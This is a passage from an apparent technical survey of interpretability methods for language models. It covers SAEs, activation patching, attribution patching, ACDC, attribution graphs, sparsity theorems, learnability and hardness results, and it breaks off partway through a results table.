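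Another variant, TopK, keeps the $k$ most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Whether a latent is kept then depends on how active the others are, so TopK can separate some concepts that no flat boundary can separate, provided they differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits a model only if all its concepts have the same number of dimensions. This is not true of a model that represents truth along one direction and days of the week in a plane.

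Each architecture therefore favours concepts with a particular geometry and can miss others. Hindupur and colleagues confirm this on synthetic data and real activations. Their design, SpaDE, recovers concepts that the standard SAEs miss. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

The training loss also shapes the dictionary, whatever the encoder. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that in an optimal dictionary no latent turns on only while another is active. For example, base64 encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A natural description would use one latent for base64 text and another for digits within it. If the two directions are perpendicular and both latents have strength 1, the penalty for each digit is $2\lambda$. A single latent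 pointing halfway between the two directions reproduces the same activation with strength $\sqrt2$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours separate latents for "digits in base64" and "letters in base64".

Merging concepts into a single latent changes the order of interactions. If a later layer responds only to text that is both base64 and a digit, the two concepts interact at order two, but in the merged dictionary the response is the effect of a single latent. Any measurement of how sparse or low-order a model's internal interactions are therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

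### From activations to outputs

None of these assumptions concerns what the rest of the model does with the activation. Suppose an activation contains two latents in perpendicular directions, with strengths $x$ and $y$ that are each 0 or 1. An SAE could reconstruct it perfectly. Two neurons in a later layer can then compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1),$$

which is 1 when exactly one latent is active and 0 otherwise. Apart from its scale, this is a parity function, so the best additive explanation of the output has an $R^2$ of zero, even though the SAE's reconstruction of the activation has an $R^2$ of 1.

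An SAE's linear decoder describes how latents combine to form an activation. Later layers determine how the latents combine to produce an output, and the SAE's training doesn't involve those layers. Bricken and colleagues note this and treat it as an advantage, because it lets them use the latents' downstream effects as a separate check. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) treat it as a reason not to build circuits from SAEs, which "decompose representations rather than computations".

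### Patching one component at a time

Circuit discovery studies a model's computation by looking for circuits, which are subsets of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carry out a given behaviour. The standard method is activation patching, an ablation that replaces a component's activation with its value on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but gives one component its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. A component that only detects that the text is English has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has little effect.

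Here the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Noising inserts corrupted values into the clean run to see what damage they cause, while denoising inserts clean values into the corrupted run to see what they restore. Let $S$ be the set of components that keep their clean values, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components. Noising component $i$ then measures $f(N\setminus\{i\})-f(N)$, and denoising it measures $f(\{i\})-f(\emptyset)$. Testing every component individually in either direction uses only $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible masks.

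Take two attention heads whose outputs $x$ and $y$ are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, build an OR from them with a single ReLU:

$$f=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y).$$

On the clean prompt, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU returns 0 and $f=1$. Ablating either $x$ or $y$ alone raises that expression to 0, but the ReLU still returns 0 and $f$ stays at 1. Only ablating both heads lowers $f$ to 0, so single ablations miss this kind of redundancy.

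An AND, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, has the opposite problem. Its output is 1 on the clean prompt, and ablating either head reduces it to 0, so each head appears to account for the whole effect.

| Function | Both intact | $x$ ablated | $y$ ablated | Both ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Plain sum, $x+y$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

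The pair's Möbius coefficient is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. It is −1 for the OR, +1 for the AND and 0 for the plain sum. The AND and the plain sum have identical single effects, so only the joint ablation distinguishes them. Larger redundancies are harder to find, because ablating parts of an OR of $k$ parts has no visible effect until a researcher ablates all $k$ together. For example, if any one of three heads is enough, ablating any two changes nothing.

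Redundancy in real models is often only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over a task when another head fails. By one estimate, they restore about 70% of the lost effect, so a single ablation detects only about 30% of it.

Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and reverses the two cases. Restoring either head of the OR restores the output, while restoring one head of the AND does nothing. Running both sweeps would therefore find all the heads in these examples, but it does not work for every circuit. Suppose the output requires heads (A and B) or (C and D). Each head then has zero effect in both sweeps, because noising it leaves the other pair working and denoising it leaves its partner still missing.

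### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching approximates all these runs with gradients. It estimates the effect of patching component $i$ as

$$\hat I_i=\bigl(a_i^{\text{corrupted}}-a_i^{\text{clean}}\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i},$$

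with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. The whole set of estimates costs two forward passes and one backward pass.

The gradient is the slope at one point, so the estimate is poor if the function bends between the clean and corrupted values. Kramár and colleagues found that attention often causes this problem. When a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change has almost no effect, but a full patch may redirect the head completely. Important components can also score low when their direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel, since a small error in either can then remove most of the estimate. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass, removing one layer's contribution each time. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found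 an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between estimated and true patching effects.

A second-order expansion shows where interactions enter. If $\delta_i$ is the change in component $i$, $g_i$ its gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the effect of patching many components together is approximately

$$\sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j.$$

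Attribution patching keeps only the gradient terms, so its prediction for a joint patch is always a sum of single scores. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the terms with $H_{ii}$, which describe how the output curves as one component changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, a multi-step version of this correction reduces the error by up to 82%. Most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, and it barely correlates with the curvature of the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang leave out the pairwise interactions, the terms with $H_{ij}$, because these do not affect a ranking of single components and computing them all would take on the order of $n^2$ operations.

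Better estimates of single effects do not help with the OR, because its true single effects are zero. Its gradients on the clean prompt are also zero, because the ReLU is in its flat region. For the AND, both gradients are 1. They correctly predict the effect of each single ablation, but they predict a joint effect of −2 when the true value is −1.

One successor, EAP-IG, replaces the gradient at the clean prompt with the average gradient along a path to the corrupted prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this corrects underestimates where the function is locally flat. Suppose the two heads in the OR shrink from 1 to 0 together. Each head's gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so the average is 1/2. The AND has a gradient of 1 and then 0, which also averages to 1/2. The additive function $(x+y)/2$ has a gradient of 1/2 throughout, so its average is the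 same. The averaged scores identify both heads as relevant in all three cases, but they cannot show whether one head is enough, both are needed, or their effects add.

### Automated pruning of connections

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that removes a model's connections one at a time. It treats the model as a graph in which an edge joins each component to every later component that uses its output. Starting from the model's output and working backwards, it replaces one edge's value with a corrupted value and measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the original ones. If the replacement increases that distance by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests the next one with all earlier removals still in place.

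Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already identified by hand as part of the circuit.

Because removals accumulate, ACDC finds only one of the two heads in the OR. It tests one head's edge and removes it because the output doesn't change. The other head is now essential, so its edge stays. The order of the tests determines which head ends up in the circuit. The circuit reproduces the behaviour, but disabling it in the full model would leave the behaviour intact because the discarded head still works. For someone trying to remove a harmful behaviour, this omission could matter more than a failure to reproduce the output.

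ACDC can also lose a behaviour that depends weakly on very many edges, because it compares the threshold $\tau$ with the change from each removal and does not limit the total change. If removing each of a thousand edges adds $0.9\tau$ to the discrepancy, the algorithm removes all of them, for a total of $900\tau$.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three families of methods on ORs, ANDs and plain sums. With noising, all three find ANDs and sums. On an OR, greedy searches like ACDC and methods that learn a mask over all edges by gradient descent keep only some of the inputs, and attribution patching finds none. With denoising, the results for ORs and ANDs swap. Chen and colleagues therefore run both and compare the circuits. An edge that appears only with noising belongs to an AND, one that appears only with denoising belongs to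 an OR, and one that appears in both belongs to a sum. This works only if the two runs are equally strict, since otherwise some sums look like ANDs or ORs. The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, which excludes nested cases like (A and B) or (C and D). *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also combines noising and denoising.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proposes a more general check. The researcher patches many different combinations of components, fits an additive model to the results, and tests it on held-out combinations. If a consistent error remains, the researcher adds terms for pairs of components. This method resembles the masking methods for inputs and can miss large ANDs for the same reason.

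### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how active latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents can stand in for the MLP's computation. In their cross-layer version, latents read the token's vector $x^\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

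$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell\bigr),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^\ell$ contains the latents' strengths and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. When transcoders replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the modified model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

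To match the original model exactly on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoders' errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to each token) and the normalisation denominators (which rescale each vector according to its size) at their values from the original run. Every latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the strength of $s$ multiplied by a fixed weight. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* had already combined SAEs and transcoders to make a similar graph for GPT-2 Small.

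The graph is linear up to each latent's threshold, but its edges do not show what happens at the threshold, so two graphs with identical edges can represent different computations. Suppose two latents each contribute 0.6 to a third. If the third latent's threshold is 1, it activates only when both contribute, which makes it an AND. If its threshold is 0.5, removing one contribution only lowers its activation from 1.2 to 0.6, so the effects add.

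A single latent can compute only some interactions. If it is active for the sums 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because the contributions to its input from the first two sums add up to the same total as those from the other two. A latent that is active only when the sum is 5 therefore needs intermediate latents. More complicated interactions can still appear in an attribution graph, but as chains across several layers that researchers have to recognise and test.

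The OR can be missing from the graph. Its only nonlinear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, is inactive on the clean prompt, and attribution graphs normally include only active latents. If a transcoder learned the same unit, the graph would show no path from either head through it to the output. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which latents for familiar names suppress latents that lead the model to decline to answer. They identified the suppressed latents by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

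Freezing attention hides another set of interactions. A head sets a token's weight by multiplying information from that token with information from the current one, so each attention score is a sum of pairwise interactions between latents at the two positions. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because certain heads attend to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph shows an edge from "Sally" to the prediction but not the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention. Including these interactions would require scoring pairs of latents, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents.

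Normalisation makes many latents interact at once. Its denominator depends on the size of the whole vector, so strengthening one latent slightly changes the effect of every other. The graph treats the denominator as a fixed number. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is one reason their linear version of the model often predicts the wrong size for a perturbation's effects.

Whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct goes into error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error nodes can dominate on unusual text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

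The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They score each node by its total influence on the output along all paths, then keep the nodes that account for about 80% of that influence and the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Pruning preserves the explanation when a few strong paths produce the output, but it can remove much of the explanation when thousands of weak contributions produce the output together. The influence score also adds up separate paths, so it does not show whether two paths matter only in combination.

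Ameisen and colleagues check the graphs by perturbing latents in the original model. Across 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first latent on the second. They ablated only one latent at a time, so even a high correlation doesn't rule out large interactions. In their case studies, they perturb groups of related latents together, but mainly to check the direction of the effects.

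The table compares these assumptions with those of the input methods.

| Method | Structural prior | Functions it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO, LIME, SHAP | Effects of input features add up | Parities and large ANDs |
| Faith-Shap | No interaction exceeds a fixed order | Interactions above the cap |
| SPEX | A few low-order Fourier coefficients dominate | Large ANDs, and parities above the decoding limit |
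| ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP | Smaller combinations point to larger ones | Isolated parities |
| SAEs | A few concepts are active, each with a direction, and they add | Concepts with a different geometry, and all interactions in later layers |
| Activation patching, one part at a time | Every important part has an effect by itself | ORs with noising, ANDs with denoising, nested gates with both |
| Attribution patching | The output is linear near the clean prompt | The same gates, and parts in flat regions |
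| ACDC | Each important edge matters once earlier removals are in place | All but one input to an OR, and behaviour spread over many weak edges |
| Attribution graphs | A few active latents and strong paths explain one prompt, with attention and normalisation fixed | Interactions that set attention or normalisation, ORs that work through inactive latents, and behaviour spread over many weak paths |

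## What mathematics says about when interactions are sparse

A proof can show that some class of networks must have the structure these methods assume, but the result applies to a trained model only if the model meets the proof's conditions.

### A sparsity theorem

Ren and colleagues prove that a network has few large Möbius coefficients if it meets three conditions. Their value function is the log-odds of the correct answer. Let $\bar u(m)$ be the average of $f(S)-f(\emptyset)$ over all masks that keep exactly $m$ of the $n$ features. The conditions are:

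- Capped order: no interaction involves more than $M$ features, for some $M$ smaller than $n$.
- Rising confidence: $\bar u(m)$ never falls as $m$ increases.
- Gradual decline: for some constant $p$, $\bar u(m')\ge(m'/m)^p\,\bar u(m)$ whenever $m'\le m$. With $p=1$, hiding half of the visible features costs at most half of the average confidence. With $p=2$, it costs at most three quarters.

The proof starts from totals. Let $A_k$ be the sum of all interactions of order $k$. A given set of $k$ features is fully visible in a fraction $\binom mk/\binom nk$ of the masks that keep $m$ features, so

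$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\binom mk}{\binom nk}\,A_k.$$

The averages at enough different values of $m$ therefore determine every $A_k$. Gradual decline limits the average with $m$ visible features to $\bar u(m)\le m^p\,\bar u(1)$, so the full prompt scores at most $n^p$ times as much as the average single feature. From this, Ren and colleagues derive that each $A_k$ grows at most as fast as $n^{p+\delta}\,\bar u(1)$, where $\delta$ is a correction term.

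The last step turns totals into counts. Call an interaction salient if its size is at least some threshold $\tau$, and let $R_k$ be the number of salient interactions of order $k$. Let $\eta_k$ be the share of order-$k$ strength that survives when positive and negative interactions cancel, which is $|A_k|$ divided by the sum of the absolute values. Then

$$R_k\le\frac{|A_k|}{\tau\,\eta_k}=O\!\left(\frac{n^{p+\delta}\,\bar u(1)}{\tau\,\eta_k}\right).$$

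With 100 features, $p=1.5$ and $\delta=0$, the factor $n^{p+\delta}$ is 1,000, while there are 75 million possible interactions of order five.

Much of the sparsity comes from the cap on order, which by itself limits the number of interactions to roughly $n^M$. The other two conditions lower the exponent from $M$ to $p+\delta$. How far they lower it is uncertain, because the upper limit on $\delta$ depends on the interactions themselves. The theorem assumes that high-order interactions are absent, so it cannot be used as evidence that they are. Ren and colleagues defend the cap by arguing that an interaction among 100 features, which disappears when any one of them is hidden, would normally be an overfitted pattern that networks rarely learn. This argument is plausible for ordinary behaviour, but not for a trigger that someone deliberately trains into a model.

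The bound can also fail to rule out dense interactions when positive and negative interactions cancel. Suppose each of 100 words contributes 1 to the output, and each of the 4,950 pairs contributes +1 or −1, with equal numbers of each. The pairs cancel in every average, so $\bar u(m)=m$. All three conditions hold, with $M=2$ and $p=1$, yet there are 4,950 pairwise interactions, each as large in magnitude as a single-word effect. The bound is infinite here because $\eta_2=0$.

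Cancelling interactions do occur in trained models. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions while fine-tuning language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Early fine-tuning removed many interactions that largely cancelled one another, and those that remained were mainly low-order. With further training, high-order cancelling interactions appeared as the gap between training and test error widened, so the theorem is weakest for overfitted models.

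The conditions are also stricter than sparsity requires. An AND of three features has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, but it violates gradual decline because its average is zero when one feature is visible and positive when three are.

### Measurements on three language models

Ren and colleagues checked their theorem on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They chose ten words from each sentence as features, which gives 1,024 possible interactions. An interaction counted as salient if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one.

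| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with rising confidence | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions, average | 28.7 | 50.5 | 30.1 |
| Upper bound from the theorem, average | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

The exponent $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5, so confidence declined gradually under masking. The sentences that violated the rising-confidence condition had a larger number of salient interactions, averaging 43 to 80 across the three models, but this was still a small fraction of the 1,024 possible interactions. The theorem does not apply to those sentences, so their sparsity must have some other explanation.

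These measurements barely test the cap, because Ren and colleagues set $M=9$, which for ten words excludes only the interaction among all ten. They also plotted interaction strength by order and found that high-order interactions were usually close to zero. This is more direct evidence for the cap, but ten-word inputs can't show whether interactions among more than ten words are also weak. The count of salient interactions also omits the combined effect of the nearly 1,000 others, although their sizes fall off roughly exponentially.

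A researcher could test two of the conditions on a frontier model with relatively little computation, even for long prompts. They could sample random masks at each level of masking and measure whether average confidence falls as more of the input is masked, and how gradually. The cap on interaction size has no test that takes similarly little computation, because random masks almost never leave every input to a large AND unmasked.

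### Functions that break the conditions

Ren and colleagues list several cases in which interactions are not sparse. In one, random noise in the output gives every Möbius coefficient a random value. In another, the output is a parity function of the visible features, which violates the condition of rising confidence because its sign reverses with each feature revealed.

An OR over many inputs exceeds the cap. In their example, a network recognises the sky if any one of many blue patches is visible. They argue that such an OR amounts to a single concept, so a researcher could remove it from the output and find sparse interactions in what remains. This works only if the researcher recognises the OR.

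Periodic functions such as $f(S)=\sin\bigl(\sum_{i\in S}x_i\bigr)$ can violate both the cap and rising confidence. How dense their interactions are depends on the angle each feature adds. If every feature adds the same angle $\theta$, the Möbius coefficient of a set of $k$ features has magnitude at most $(2\sin(\theta/2))^k$. For angles below 60°, this bound shrinks as $k$ increases, so the low orders dominate, while for angles above 60° it grows.

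The last exception is a task that needs every part of the input, such as deciding whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. Here $p$ may be large, and confidence may not rise as more of the sequence is revealed. Ren and colleagues consider such parity tasks untypical of classification. But language models also do arithmetic and write code, where changing a single character can change the answer.

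### Why training may favour low order

The theorem applies to any network that meets its conditions, regardless of how the network was trained. Other researchers have studied which functions training is likely to produce. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that transformers have difficulty learning functions that are sensitive to many parts of the input at once.

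They consider functions that map a string of $n$ bits to +1 or −1. The average sensitivity of such a function is the number of bits that would reverse the output if flipped, averaged over all strings. It is $n$ for parity, about $\sqrt n$ for majority (whether most bits are ones) and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. In Fourier terms, average sensitivity is

$$\sum_T |T|\,F(T)^2.$$

The squared coefficients of a ±1 function sum to 1, so average sensitivity is the average order of its Fourier weight.

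Sensitive functions are difficult for transformers because attention averages information over positions. On a long input, flipping one bit typically changes that average very little, so the network must magnify a tiny difference to reverse its output. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which magnifies differences when the spread is small. But a slight change to the weights can then change the divisor by a large factor, and the network no longer computes the function. Hahn and Rofin prove that for any sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity, even tiny random weight changes cause large errors on long enough inputs. Networks that compute parity are therefore isolated, since most networks with nearly the same weights compute something much less sensitive.

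Their experiments agree with this. In transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the error from small weight changes grew with string length for parity. For majority and the first-bit function, the error was orders of magnitude lower and increased little with length. They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions. The learned functions were less sensitive than the originals.

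This bias favours some of the structure that interpretability methods assume, but low average sensitivity does not guarantee sparsity or low order. Transformers learn the majority function well, yet majority on an odd number of bits has a nonzero Fourier coefficient on every set of odd size. About two thirds of its Fourier weight is at order one, and the rest is spread over exponentially many sets. An AND of twenty features has an average sensitivity of 0.00004, because flipping a feature changes the output only when the other nineteen are all present. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect training to avoid large ANDs.

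The results also cover only very long inputs and transformer encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, unlike in most large language models. Hahn and Rofin analyse the error around a finished solution, not the path training takes. Their inputs range over all bit strings, while a value function is defined on masked versions of one prompt, so the argument extends to masking only by analogy.

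### Staircases and leaps

A function can also be slow to learn because its simpler parts don't help a learner find the more complex ones. The merged-staircase property, which determines whether greedy trees can find a function efficiently, comes from research on this problem in neural networks. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) study two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. They prove that the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for these networks to learn a function of a few relevant bits from a number of examples proportional to $d$, the total number of bits.

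Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this with a measure called the leap. Arrange a function's nonzero Fourier terms in the order that keeps the largest number of new features in any one term as small as possible. That number is the leap, $L$. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly as

$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}.$$

With 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, a staircase (leap 1) takes about 100 steps to learn, and a lone parity of four features (leap 4) takes about a million. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using a modified training procedure.

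The difference comes from the signal available at the start of training. For a lone parity of four features, the gradient's correlation with the relevant term is of order $d^{-3/2}$, or about 0.001 for 100 inputs, and the network must find all four features together. A staircase is easier because learning each term helps the network find the next, which is also why staircases suit greedy trees.

Training therefore favours hierarchy more than low order. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on 100 inputs. The target had Fourier terms of order 1, 5, 9 and 14, each containing all the features of the previous one. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped as the network learned each term, including the one of order 14. A method with a low cap on order would miss most of this function. The function also lacks the merged-staircase property, because its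 terms add four or five features at a time, so the greedy trees in ProxySPEX could not recover it efficiently. The network got past these leaps by training for longer.

The theory covers targets that depend on a small, fixed number of independent inputs. Words in real text are highly correlated, and these correlations can help a model learn interactions in ways the theory leaves out. Frontier models also have many layers and very long training runs, so these results suggest which interactions are hard to learn but cannot rule out any of them in a trained model.

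### Step-by-step reasoning

A model can compute a sensitive function through simple steps if it writes down intermediate results. To find the parity of a long string, it can keep a running parity and update it one bit at a time, so each step depends on just two values however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. When they trained a transformer to write out the running parity, small weight changes caused little error even on strings of about 300 bits.

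Intermediate steps also make parity easier to learn. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) study the parity of an unknown subset of $k$ out of $d$ bits. If $k$ grows in proportion to $d$ and the training data contain only final answers, gradient-based training needs more than polynomially many steps, because different parities are uncorrelated and the gradient therefore contains almost no information about which one is correct. This lower bound applies to approximate gradients with certain worst-case errors. Algorithms that compare individual examples directly can solve the problem much faster.

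Kim and Suzuki then split the task into a tree of two-bit parities. For eight relevant bits, the tree computes the parities of four pairs, then the parities of two pairs of those results, then the answer, which takes seven steps in total. A one-layer transformer learns the whole task in one gradient update if training supplies the correct result of every step. Without those results as inputs, it can still learn in a logarithmic number of updates if extra data lets it check its own steps. These proofs are about a transformer designed for the task, in which attention depends only on position and a fixed function converts the average of two bits into their parity.

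Written reasoning also affects what a masking experiment measures. Suppose a model finds the parity of ten bits by writing the running parity after each bit, and a researcher changes bits in the prompt but leaves the written steps in place. The final answer depends only on the last bit and the written result before it, which is an interaction of order two. If the model instead rewrites its steps after each change, the answer is the parity of all ten bits. Both measurements are correct, but they use different value functions. The answer can therefore depend on a high-order interaction among the prompt bits even when each step involves only a low-order one.

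### What a single score cannot determine

Some limits on explanation apply even without interactions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if it meets Shapley's efficiency axiom, with the model's average output on a baseline in place of $f(\emptyset)$. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input.

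The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and $f(1)=1$. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(1)-f(0)$, which is +1 if $f(0)=0$ and −1 if $f(0)=2$. In both cases $f$ could be increasing near the input, so the sign of the score does not show whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general: for any score and any behaviour near the input, a moderately flexible class of models contains a model that has that score and behaves that way. A test based only on the score therefore cannot guarantee better results than random guessing about local behaviour. The theorem requires a feature with a continuous range of values and a baseline that extends outside the local region, so it does not directly cover features that can only be visible or hidden. The parity function in the earlier Shapley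 calculation causes a similar failure for those features.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight tabular and image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at identifying features that the output was sensitive to. Simpler local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but not on images. They recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on inputs with the relevant changes, which is practical for one feature but not for every combination of many features.

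*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for correlated features, which can often substitute for one another in a model. It shows that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning it orders every pair. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently.

### The cost of finding the smallest explanation

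A researcher may instead want the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this problem in networks made only of MLP layers. One version is to decide whether some circuit of at most $u$ neurons gives the same output as the full network on one input. This is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless a widely believed conjecture is false. The problem remains hard when the network's depth is limited, and many versions are hard even to approximate.

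A less demanding task, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy. This kind of circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron without which the behaviour fails, but it may also contain unnecessary neurons. A binary search can find such a circuit by taking the neurons in any order and testing how many can be removed from the front before the behaviour fails. Each test halves the range of possible answers, so a million neurons take about 20 tests. The search confirms only one neuron as essential to the circuit, which is a much weaker result than a list of all the essential ones.

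Finding the smallest sufficient explanation of a prediction is also hard. A sufficient explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take within an allowed range. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that finding the smallest one is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for general networks. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, and researchers believe the hardest of them are harder than NP-complete problems. Here the choice is a set of features, and the responses are the values of the others.

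Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that limiting the order of interactions is not enough to make finding the smallest sufficient explanation tractable. Their models add up the outputs of small networks, each of which uses only a few features. If every small network uses one feature, finding the explanation takes a number of checks proportional to the size of the model, and each check uses a verification program to prove bounds on the output. But once the small networks can use several features, the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even if each network uses no more than a fixed number of features.

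The arrangement of the interactions also matters. If the features split into groups of at most $s$, with no interactions between groups, Refaeli and colleagues can again find the smallest explanation with a number of checks proportional to the model's size, for a fixed $s$. Their algorithm computes how much each group could change the output for every choice of fixed features, then combines the results. This condition is stricter than having few interactions. With 100 features, a chain of 99 pairwise interactions includes only 2% of all pairs but connects every feature into one group. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee, although the smallest explanation may be easy to find for other reasons.

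Refaeli and colleagues compared their algorithm on nine tabular datasets with a greedy search that removes features one at a time as long as the prediction remains guaranteed. In models with small groups, their algorithm produced smaller explanations on average for every dataset. For one set of credit applications, its explanations included 31% of the features, compared with 66% for the greedy search. The computation was already substantially harder with interactions of order four and groups of up to six features.

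These worst-case hardness results show that no efficient algorithm can work for every network, but a particular frontier model might still be an easy case. The models that Refaeli and colleagues explain are easy because their designers chose which features could interact. In a trained language model, a researcher would first have to discover the interaction graph, and the available search methods assume that the graph is simple.

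## Masking experiments on language model inputs

Masking experiments measure interactions in real prompts, so they can test whether trained models have the structure that search methods assume. In studies of long inputs, researchers can mask any part of the prompt but test only a tiny sample of the possible combinations, so their findings depend on a search method. In exhaustive studies, researchers choose about ten words, usually leave the rest of the prompt visible, and test every combination of those words masked and unmasked. These studies need no search method, but they cannot show whether larger groups of words interact.

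### Faithfulness on long inputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, judged 160 film reviews ranging from 8 to about 2,000 words. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, answered questions from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and each sentence was a feature. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, and each word was a feature. For each input, they measured $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks, each hiding about half of the features.

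| Input | Best additive method | SPEX |
|---|---|---|
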